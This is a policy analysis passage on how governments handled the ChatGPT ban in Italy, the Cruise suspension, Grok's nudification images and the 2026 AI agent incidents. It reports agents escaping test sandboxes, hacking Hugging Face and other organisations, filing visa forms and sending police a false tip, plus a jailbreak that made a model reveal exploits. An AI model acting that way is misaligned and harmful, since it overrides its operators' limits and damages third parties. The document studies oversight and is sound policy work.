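In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky used the block to measure what people lose when an AI tool suddenly becomes unavailable. They collected hourly records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and publish code, on more than 8,000 professional users in Italy and other European countries. They looked mainly at releases, the finished versions of a program that a developer publishes. They compared the change in Italy with the change elsewhere over the same days to cancel out anything that affected all programmers.

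Before the block, Italian and other developers had very similar patterns through the working day. The two groups still did not differ on Friday 31 March, when the block became public, or over the weekend. Italian developers' output fell by about half on the first two working days of the next week, then recovered.

The recovery was probably due partly to people getting around the block. Google searches for ways to bypass it rose in Italy compared with a weighted average of other countries, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology.

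Losing half their output for two days would amount to one lost working day per developer. Later research suggests a smaller and more mixed effect. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that Italian developers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7 per cent. It also shows that searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, rose during the block and then returned to normal. Kreitmeir and Raschky extended their own data to more than 36,000 users in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They found that less experienced developers briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. The first estimate may be so large partly because releases are rare, so a two-day count includes few of them.

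None of this research covers students, translators or office workers, so it shows only part of the harm from the block. It also cannot show how the block benefited people's privacy.

### A fine that did not survive

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a public awareness campaign. A Rome court suspended the decision on 21 March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

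The court decided the case on jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had broken the privacy rules, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base leads cross-border cases, and OpenAI had made Ireland its base in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. That reasoning does not obviously apply to the 2023 block, because OpenAI had no European base then and any national authority could act.

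Three years after the emergency order, no court had ruled on whether its grounds were right. Even a lawful emergency measure can leave the underlying question unanswered. In this case, the regulator took so long to reach a final decision that the company had time to move.

### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which braked but also hit her. The taxi's software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over, dragging her about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries.

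Cruise showed officials a video of the crash the next day. According to the DMV, the video ended when the taxi first stopped, so officials did not see the dragging. Cruise disputed this. A law firm hired by the company reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection. They had not mentioned the dragging aloud, though more than 100 people at Cruise knew about it. The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency and received the full footage on 13 October.

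On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test cars without a driver. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023) cites regulations that allow an immediate suspension when there is "an unreasonable risk to public safety", and adds that a suspension has no set length. The DMV's main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety (Cole, 2023, *California orders Cruise off the road*).

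Boeing also kept an alarming test result from its regulator, the FAA, which therefore could not act on it. The DMV had an advantage because its rules made concealment itself a reason to suspend a permit. It did not first have to estimate how often such a crash would recur, which would have been very hard to do from one unusual accident.

The measure was also narrow. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board, and Waymo, a competitor owned by Google's parent company, kept carrying passengers on the same streets. The DMV had tried a milder step in August, getting Cruise to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine. The California Public Utilities Commission, which shares control of robotaxis with the DMV, had been less careful. San Francisco had asked it to set safety requirements before letting robotaxis expand (San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement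 on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023)), but the commission approved the expansion that August anyway.

Cruise stopped its driverless cars in other states two days after the suspension. It fixed the technical fault within weeks, recalling 950 cars in November to change how the software behaves after a crash. Regaining officials' trust was harder. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company later paid federal fines over its incomplete reports. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it, and Cruise never again carried passengers without a driver.

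The DMV's suspension was only one reason Cruise shut down. GM blamed growing competition and the cost of building the business, and a firm that had earned more trust might have returned within months. But a suspension with no end date is expensive for a company that loses money every month, and the 14 months Cruise lost gave Waymo a long lead.

### Grok, January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In late December 2025 X users began asking it to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made three million sexualised images of women and children, according to LexisNexis (2026). The group extrapolated from a sample covering 11 days, which gives about 270,000 images a day. About 23,000 of the three million images appeared to show children.

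X at first threatened its users, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The company then limited image-making on X to paying subscribers. By 15 January it had told the British regulator, Ofcom, that the Grok account could no longer create intimate images of people.

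Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same on 11 January. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, after X added safeguards, and Indonesia followed on 1 February, after X made written commitments. The blocks came quickly and had a clear condition for ending, but they covered only Grok's own website and app. People could still reach those through a VPN, and Grok's account on X kept answering users.

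Britain and the European Union investigated instead of blocking. Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It could not simply order X to switch the feature off while it investigated. It can ask a court to make internet providers block a site, but only in the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance. Griffiths (2026), who heads online safety at Ofcom, explained in *Online Safety Act*, an October letter to a House of Lords committee, that this power is slow because even a temporary court order requires about as much evidence as a final one. The letter suggested giving Ofcom a new power to order interim action in urgent cases.

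Britain's Online Safety Act covers search services, pornography and services where users share content with each other, so it applied to Grok's posts on X. But it mostly did not cover the separate Grok app, and in February Ofcom (2026) announced that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there.

The EU had a stronger power, since its Digital Services Act allows the European Commission to order interim measures when users face serious harm. On 26 January the Commission opened an investigation instead. It is examining whether X assessed Grok's risks and sent the Commission a risk report before launching the features (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk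 reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Officials could have asked about Grok when those reports arrived.

The Ofcom and EU cases were both still open in late 2026. Ofcom tested X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation to illegal content, and it had not yet issued a provisional decision (Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026)). Vergnolle described the EU case as undecided on 3 December.

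X changed Grok within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, before any ruling, which counts in favour of this approach. But regulators had no quick way to make sure the change worked. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters findings that Grok still made sexualised images on request, even when users said the people in them had not consented.

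### When there is no single switch

ChatGPT, Cruise's robotaxis and Grok were each controlled by a single company. OpenAI could block a country's access to its servers, Cruise could park its cars, and X could change which images Grok would make. Regulators could therefore stop each product without any technical skill, as long as they had the power to make the company comply.

Some developers publish their model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and uses to produce its answers. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computer, and no one can recall the copies. The cable car rule from the start of this reference then needs one more term. Officials should stop a technology if

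s × p × H > C,

where s is the share of the danger that the stop removes. In that example p × H was €4 million and the halt cost €3 million, so a halt was worthwhile only if it removed at least 75 per cent of the danger. A product under one company's control comes close to 100 per cent. For a model that thousands of people have already copied, s may be far lower, and it shrinks with every download.

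In its second big intervention against a chatbot, in January 2025, the Garante restricted two Chinese companies that run DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data, days after millions of people had downloaded the app (Garante Privacy, 2026). The order did nothing about the model's weights, which DeepSeek had also published. This mattered little because the Garante was worried about personal data going to those companies, and a copy of the model on someone's own computer sends them nothing. The same order would have been nearly useless if the danger had been what the model could help people do.

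Software that undresses people in photographs is a harder case. EU lawmakers responded to Grok and similar tools by banning AI systems that make such images without consent, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Providers of general image generators can comply by building in adequate safeguards. Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that open models such as the image generator Stable Diffusion are especially difficult to regulate because people can run and alter them at home. Under the new rules, someone who removes an open model's safeguards becomes liable for the altered version as if it were a new product, but the authorities have to find that person before they can impose a punishment.

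Even websites can be hard to shut down if their operators ignore the law. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU when the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The European Commission is therefore asking three companies it can reach, Apple, Google and Meta, how they keep such apps off their platforms (Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect*, 2026).

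Regulators also keep some control over large open models, because the biggest ones need expensive hardware and most people use them through a hosting company, which an agency can order to stop. But one decision can cover every copy only before the developer publishes the weights. Publishing can't be undone, so by the reasoning of the cable car example, it needs stronger evidence of safety than launching a chatbot that its maker can withdraw.

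### The four questions

- Timing: the Garante acted ten days after the leak, which was quick but came after the urgent part of the problem was over. The DMV let Cruise's cars run for 11 days after it had the full video, which is slow for an agency that can suspend a permit at once. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within about two weeks of the first wave of images. Ofcom contacted X even sooner, but nine months later it had reached no provisional decision.
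- Fit: the Cruise suspension fit best, because it removed the driver-free cars of the one company that had misled officials. It helped that California had written its rules for driverless vehicles. The Italian block was much broader than the leak and left the training data untouched. The best measure against Grok would have been an order to disable image editing of real people while the rest of the chatbot kept working, which is roughly what X eventually did by itself.
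- Exit: Italy published conditions within two weeks and lifted the order when OpenAI met the first of them. Cruise had a route back but no date. Malaysia and Indonesia ended their blocks in return for safeguards and promises, without a published test of whether Grok had stopped making the images.
- Cost: the Italian block cost programmers a day's work each at most, for a small gain in privacy. Suspending Cruise cost GM dearly but passengers little, since Waymo was still there. With Grok the harm was already happening, so officials did not have to guess at p. Pausing an image-editing feature would have cost almost nothing, and each day of waiting meant up to 270,000 more images, so the British and EU authorities underreacted even though they opened their investigations quickly.

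## The AI agent incidents of 2026: how governments reacted

The problems with ChatGPT, Cruise's taxis and Grok happened in public, where any regulator could see them. But most of the AI incidents of 2026 began in companies' own tests, and governments usually learned of them only when a company chose to tell them.

The systems were AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers test how well their agents can break into computers, because a model with that skill would be dangerous if criminals used it. To measure the skill fully, they often switch off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse such tasks. They run these tests in a sandbox, an environment designed to keep the agent off the open internet.

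### What happened, and when officials heard

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left a sandbox during one of these tests and entered the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion, and had announced the week before that it suspected an AI agent was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had a chance to prevent the intrusion.

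*A timeline of developments in AI safety*, by Ortutay for the Associated Press, lists similar cases at three more developers. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, announced on 30 July that it had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had hacked an outside organisation. Meta disclosed a case on 5 August. On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. The security start-up Irregular was running the tests for both Meta and Google. Its spokesperson attributed Meta's case to a test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

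Ortutay reports that critics of the industry blame careless security at the companies. That fits Meta's case, which the company attributed to a misconfigured test. It explains less of the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI found that its models had used substantial computing power to get out of the sandbox.

| Incident | When it happened | When officials or the public heard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents allegedly take control of a German website | May | The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had OpenAI's report |
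| Google's Gemini hacks three companies | May | 18 September |
| An Anthropic model files 20 incomplete applications for US visas | One in May, 19 in August | Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Australia's prime minister made it public on 24 September |
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face's servers | By mid-July | 21 July |
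| An Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide | July | Early October |

In most of these cases the delay was longer than the American pause of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) splits such delays into the time a company takes to notice an incident and the time it then takes to tell anyone. Anthropic took about two months to notice the false tip and told the police soon afterwards. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI knew about the Australian breach for a month before it told the government, by emailing a general public inbox. A legal deadline for reports would have shortened the Australian delay but not the Philadelphia one, because Anthropic had not noticed the false tip.

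### Letters, subpoenas and a protest

American states acted before the federal government did. On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI's disclosure, 15 state attorneys general asked the company to preserve all its records of the Hugging Face incident and warned that it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. On 20 August, 30 days after the disclosure, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for documents. This appears to be the first government action over these incidents that OpenAI was legally required to comply with. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in early September and issued a subpoena on 30 September, 71 days after the disclosure. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, points out that Bonta wrote of "incidents" in the plural, so the inquiry by then covered more than Hugging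 Face.

The states relied on consumer law because few other laws applied. The federal law against hacking applies to people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI had told the models to enter Hugging Face. No federal law clearly requires a company to report such an event. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. But all three states define these incidents narrowly, and Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the agents' escapes has clearly met the definition.

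Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the Medicare breach on 24 September after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He complained that the company had taken too long to disclose it. The breached portal held only aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had seen no personal information. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

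That admission applies to more than one company. A developer that has just discovered a breach has good reason to investigate before speaking, since early accounts are often wrong. But the owner of the affected system needs to know at once, even if the account is incomplete, because only the owner can check it for damage.

### OpenAI stops before anyone orders it to

The closest thing to an emergency halt in 2026 came from OpenAI itself, which deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face incident and accepted tighter controls that slowed its research. On 25 September it disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of several US government bodies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, though it found no sign of a breach. The same day Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI, reported that agents apparently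 from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office.

On 26 September, day 67, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models. Two days later it delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI was in a better position to act than any regulator. It had the logs, knew how capable the unreleased models were, and could stop them without a hearing. But no authority had ordered the pause, so the company could end it at any time and its competitors had no duty to follow. The FAA grounded every operator's MD-11s a day after UPS stopped flying its own, but no regulator imposed a similar halt on AI developers.

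### Washington's autumn

In August, the White House prepared a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework had not been published. The administration became much more active at the end of that month.

On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence". Federal documents have since used "super intelligence" or "SI". He also signed an accord with the heads of leading AI companies. Fischer and Presta list OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia as signatories. The companies endorsed outside auditors and precautions against cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended actions by their models. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it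 has no legal force. Days later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, threatened legal action over unsafe AI products.

On 4 October Trump unveiled the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications, which one of its models had filed on the real website after a practice form failed to load. Officials had processed none of them. The task force responded that companies must immediately disclose and fix incidents involving their models, and called this a national security obligation. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that the task force's statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

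The demand came on day 80. Anthropic had just done what the task force wanted, so the threat mattered more to companies that had kept quiet. But those companies also had the least to fear from a rule without a penalty.

The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to recommend what the government should do. It commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers and assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, to design a system for developers to warn the government of breaches. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards.

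After Fukushima, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its task force within about two weeks and had its recommendations within four months. The Super Intelligence Force began 75 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and its deadline falls almost seven months after the disclosure. Some of the difference was unavoidable, because the nuclear regulator had an expert staff and a licence for every reactor, but the White House did not need to take ten weeks to choose someone to lead the work.

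### A definition of losing control

The day after the meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published advice for companies that train or test advanced agents.

The most useful part of NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is its definition of a control incident. One occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that break the limits its operator set on the task, or the safeguards that let people oversee it. Two details of the definition matter:

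- The action must be uninstructed. If an outsider plants a malicious command and the agent obeys it, someone has directed the agent, so the agencies treat this as a different problem.
- Nobody outside the company has to suffer. An agent that escapes its sandbox and does nothing else has still caused a control incident.

The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The visa applications easily fit the definition of a control incident, although no one hacked anything. They would probably not count under the state laws.

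The advice lists ten practices, which include giving agents only the access they need, building a way to stop them quickly, preserving evidence, notifying the government, and checking that containment works before letting the agents resume. That check is an exit condition like the one the FAA imposed on the 737 MAX, but companies can ignore it because all ten practices are voluntary.

NIST's centre for AI standards, part of the Commerce Department, was one of the offices behind the advice. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), published on 8 November, the centre's staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office at that office's request, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. In an emergency, an evaluator that answers to politicians may find it harder to publish an unwelcome result.

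### A threat becomes an offer

On 12 November the task force changed its approach. At a private White House meeting, its officials advised agencies to limit companies' liability to regulators over cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that developers would report critical incidents. A month before, it had warned developers of unspecified consequences, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026).

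There is a sound argument for the change, even though it looks weak. Hoefer explains that a candid report records what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Other developers need those details to prevent the next incident, but a prosecutor can use them to prove a case. A company that expects punishment will therefore disclose less, report later and go through lawyers. The Federal Aviation Administration has had a similar bargain with American pilots for decades. It normally waives penalties for those who promptly report their own accidental rule-breaking to a programme run by NASA, and the reports have exposed many hazards that no one would otherwise have admitted to.

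The aviation bargain excludes accidents and crimes, and a pilot who stays silent still risks the full penalty if the FAA finds out. The White House's offer seems to lack these limits. The task force has offered relief to companies that report but has named no penalty for those that don't. California, by contrast, could suspend Cruise's permits for misleading its regulator.

The offer may also be of limited value to a company. It was advice to federal agencies, given in a closed meeting, and it does not bind the attorneys general of Alabama and California, who had sent the only subpoenas. A developer deciding in December whether to report an incident to the federal government still had to consider that a state might demand the same report a week later.

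While Congress was drafting AI bills and California put forward further proposals in November, the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, cites experts who doubt that American law covers damage by an agent that acted on its own. If they are right, the administration was encouraging regulators to hold back and relying on courts to discipline the companies, though the courts might have no law to apply.

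### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act had imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models such as OpenAI's since 2025, but the European Commission could not yet enforce them when OpenAI made its disclosure. The Commission gained the power to investigate developers, order corrections and impose fines 12 days later, on 2 August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address.

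By 9 September the Commission had used the new powers to ask some unnamed developers about their security, safety and copyright practices, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). It was also looking into the German website. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying it was "not the first time" people had lost control of AI agents. In October the Commission confirmed that its AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

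*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said it was still studying the companies' replies. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. The Commission had opened a formal investigation into Grok about a month after the images began to spread, but it had now held its new powers for four months without opening one into OpenAI or Anthropic.

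The Commission's caution has a legal explanation, since Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the act applies at all. They disagree on two points:

- The act exempts research, and the agents escaped during testing. The Commission could answer that the company failed to assess the risks of its internal research properly, and that a model which has entered someone else's servers is no longer only a research matter.
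- Developers must report "serious incidents", which the act describes in terms of death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property. The Hugging Face breach arguably caused none of these. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind a court.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, so the doubt did not keep the EU from learning about it. But a company under less public pressure could use the same doubt to justify not reporting an incident.

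China reacted mostly with statements of principle and guidance. *Who's watching the machines?* (2026), published on 3 August in the state magazine Beijing Review, argued that the Hugging Face case had exposed a gap in AI security that nobody could ignore. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for stronger AI security, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). China's official frameworks from 2024 and 2025 mentioned loss of control, and the country was turning them into rules that leave decisions with an agent's user. It then released a new framework warning that AI may begin to accelerate its own development. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) argues that the United States and China should also let their companies and researchers share safety information directly.

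China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, addressed the liability question that American lawyers were still debating. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes a court opinion that makes the provider of a software-based AI system liable for harm if the provider was at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care when a system is more autonomous. A Chinese victim of a runaway agent would therefore need to show that the company was careless, but not that anyone intended the break-in. The opinion settles who pays after the harm but does little to inform officials about an incident while it is happening.

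### Paralysis, restraint or a slow start

The record up to 6 December supports three different readings, and each has some good evidence behind it.

Those who think governments froze can point out that in the 138 days after OpenAI's disclosure, no authority publicly ordered a developer to change how it tests or trains its agents. The only binding steps were demands for information. The White House announced a new name for the technology before it announced anyone to deal with the incidents, and its one stern demand became an offer of leniency within five weeks. OpenAI judged the danger serious enough to stop its own training, which makes it hard to argue that there was nothing for governments to do.

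But attorneys general wrote within two weeks and issued a subpoena within a month, and the federal government produced a usable definition of a control incident 12 days after it set up its task force, so neither was paralyzed. Officials also did not know most of what appears in the table above. The FDA was just as badly informed about virus testing in February 2020, but it could have found out sooner by asking.

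The case for restraint is that the agents did little harm. According to Fischer and Presta, most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data. The State Department neither rejected nor lost anything, and Hugging Face contained the intrusion by itself. A general halt on training would have cost developers a lot of money and delayed useful products. Even a narrower halt on hacking tests would have made it harder for developers and governments to find out how dangerous a model is. The companies were also fairly open. OpenAI published a technical report and let two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study how its models had behaved.

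This is a good argument against a general halt, but it relies too much on the harm so far. Under the rule from the start of this reference, a stop is worthwhile if p × H exceeds C. Anthropic's review found three incidents in 141,000 test runs, or one for every 47,000, which gives a rough estimate of p. If incidents occur at random at that rate, the chance of getting through another 141,000 runs without one is about 5 per cent. The true rate may since have fallen, because companies have repaired the faulty test environments. It may also be higher, because the review may have missed some cases. Either way, another escape was likely, and the main uncertainty was H, the harm a more capable agent might do. The FAA grounded the 737-9 MAX after a blowout that killed no one, because another blowout might have killed people.

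Restraint also requires officials to know about an incident and choose to tolerate it. They may have shown restraint after the Hugging Face breach in July, but their inaction on the Medicare portal, the visa forms and Google's three companies was not restraint during the months when only the developers knew.

Most of the record can be explained by governments' slow start on reporting. Nearly everything they did concerned information: the preservation letter, the subpoenas, Australia's protest, the European questions, the federal definition and the offer on liability. These steps were sensible but came in a poor order, because officials debated who was to blame for the incidents they knew about before they had a way to hear about the rest.

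In late July the White House or the Commission could have responded better, with little effort, by publicly asking every developer of advanced models to search its test records and report any escape within 30 days. Anthropic published the results of its review nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, so the work was feasible. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public about its hacks, so it probably knew by late July. A request then would have forced Google either to disclose the hacks or to conceal them from a government, which is much riskier than not issuing a press release.

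The companies had strong reasons to cooperate that month, even with a request that had no legal force, because the public was alarmed and legislators were looking for someone to blame. Such a request might still have produced nothing, since Washington had no clear statute and Brussels had to wait until 2 August, but officials would have learned from a refusal which companies to investigate.

### The four questions

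- Timing: the first binding demand for documents took 30 days, and no binding order to change conduct had followed by day 138. The more costly delay was in asking all developers for reports. The federal demand came on day 80, when the hacks of the three companies that Google disclosed were already more than four months old.
- Fit: the federal guidance suits the hazard well, because it counts an escape that hurts no one as a control incident and defines near-misses as well. State laws that wait for deaths or catastrophic danger suit it badly. The state subpoenas went only to OpenAI, although Anthropic, Meta and Google had reported the same kind of failure.
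- Exit: the advice on liability runs for 12 months and can be extended, but the White House named no test for deciding whether it had worked. A sensible one would be whether companies report incidents that journalists and victims have not already found. The federal practices include a good condition for restarting an agent, which no company has to meet.
- Cost: governments spent little and imposed little, and the known harm was small. The main cost of delay was ignorance. By December officials had a list of incidents that companies, victims and reporters had brought to light, and no way to tell how many were missing.

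## What governments could do in an acute AI incident

In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face breach, US export controls led Anthropic to take two of its newest models offline, although the government had not ordered a shutdown. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards of one model, Fable 5, so that it would identify security flaws in software and show how to exploit them. The Commerce Department responded by barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everybody, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month.

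American officials would probably improvise in much the same way in a sudden AI emergency. No federal law lets them order a dangerous model offline, so they would look for an older law they could stretch.

### What officials can order today

The main federal candidates all have limits that matter in an AI incident.

| Law | What it allows | Why it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce can restrict foreign access to a technology | It does not cover American users, except by accident as in June |
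| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president can block dealings with foreign people and companies | The threat must come largely from abroad, and the law protects the exchange of information |
| Defense Production Act | The government can put its own orders first and demand information from industry | It can make a company supply something, but not withdraw a product |
| Communications Act, section 706 | The president can close wired communications facilities | It requires war or the threat of war, and a chatbot is not clearly such a facility |

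The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can also ask a judge for a temporary order against a company they accuse of breaking consumer law. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face breach, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). But a judge would want evidence that the company had probably broken the law, which is a different question from whether its model is dangerous.

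California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and protects employees who report dangers. Incident reports due within 15 days go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and those due within 24 hours go to an authority that can act, such as the police, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. The law does not give either recipient the power to stop an AI model.

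The European Union has the most direct power. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model, and request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine. The Commission has had these powers since August 2026, but as of early December it had not restricted or withdrawn a model. Before doing so, it normally has to give the company at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case it can act at once and hear from the company afterwards, and the EU's courts can review the decision.

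The Commission still needs someone to report the emergency to it. A voluntary code of practice gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026).

Britain has no AI law of this kind, but its Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is broad enough to cover an AI emergency. Ministers can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including loss of life and disruption of health services or communications. They must show that the regulations are necessary and that existing law would be too slow or too weak. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new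 ones. Courts can strike down the regulations. No British government has used this part of the act, even for COVID-19. A foreign AI company with no staff or servers in Britain could ignore the regulations, and ministers would then have to order British internet providers to block it.

Chinese officials have fewer legal obstacles. Companies that offer generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion must register them and pass a security assessment, and regulators can order a service suspended. China's general Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any disaster into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. The national emergency plan of February 2025 added AI security incidents to a list that includes earthquakes and epidemics. Official guidelines issued that September apply these phases to generative AI and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

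Zhang and colleagues still find that China is underprepared for an AI catastrophe, because its rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security failures. They recommend that regulators require developers to test models for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to what they will do if they find any. Test results would help a government that can stop any service decide which one to stop.

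### The proposals of late 2026

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. The secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

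*AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the bill would be triggered by an emergency such as a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. That is a low bar, since it could include almost any harmful mistake.

The bill is much narrower about which systems and incidents it covers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) lists the conditions:

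- Training the system must have cost more than $100 million in computing.
- A company that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.
- The incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a system's weaknesses.

The bill that followed the Hugging Face breach would not have covered it, because the breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

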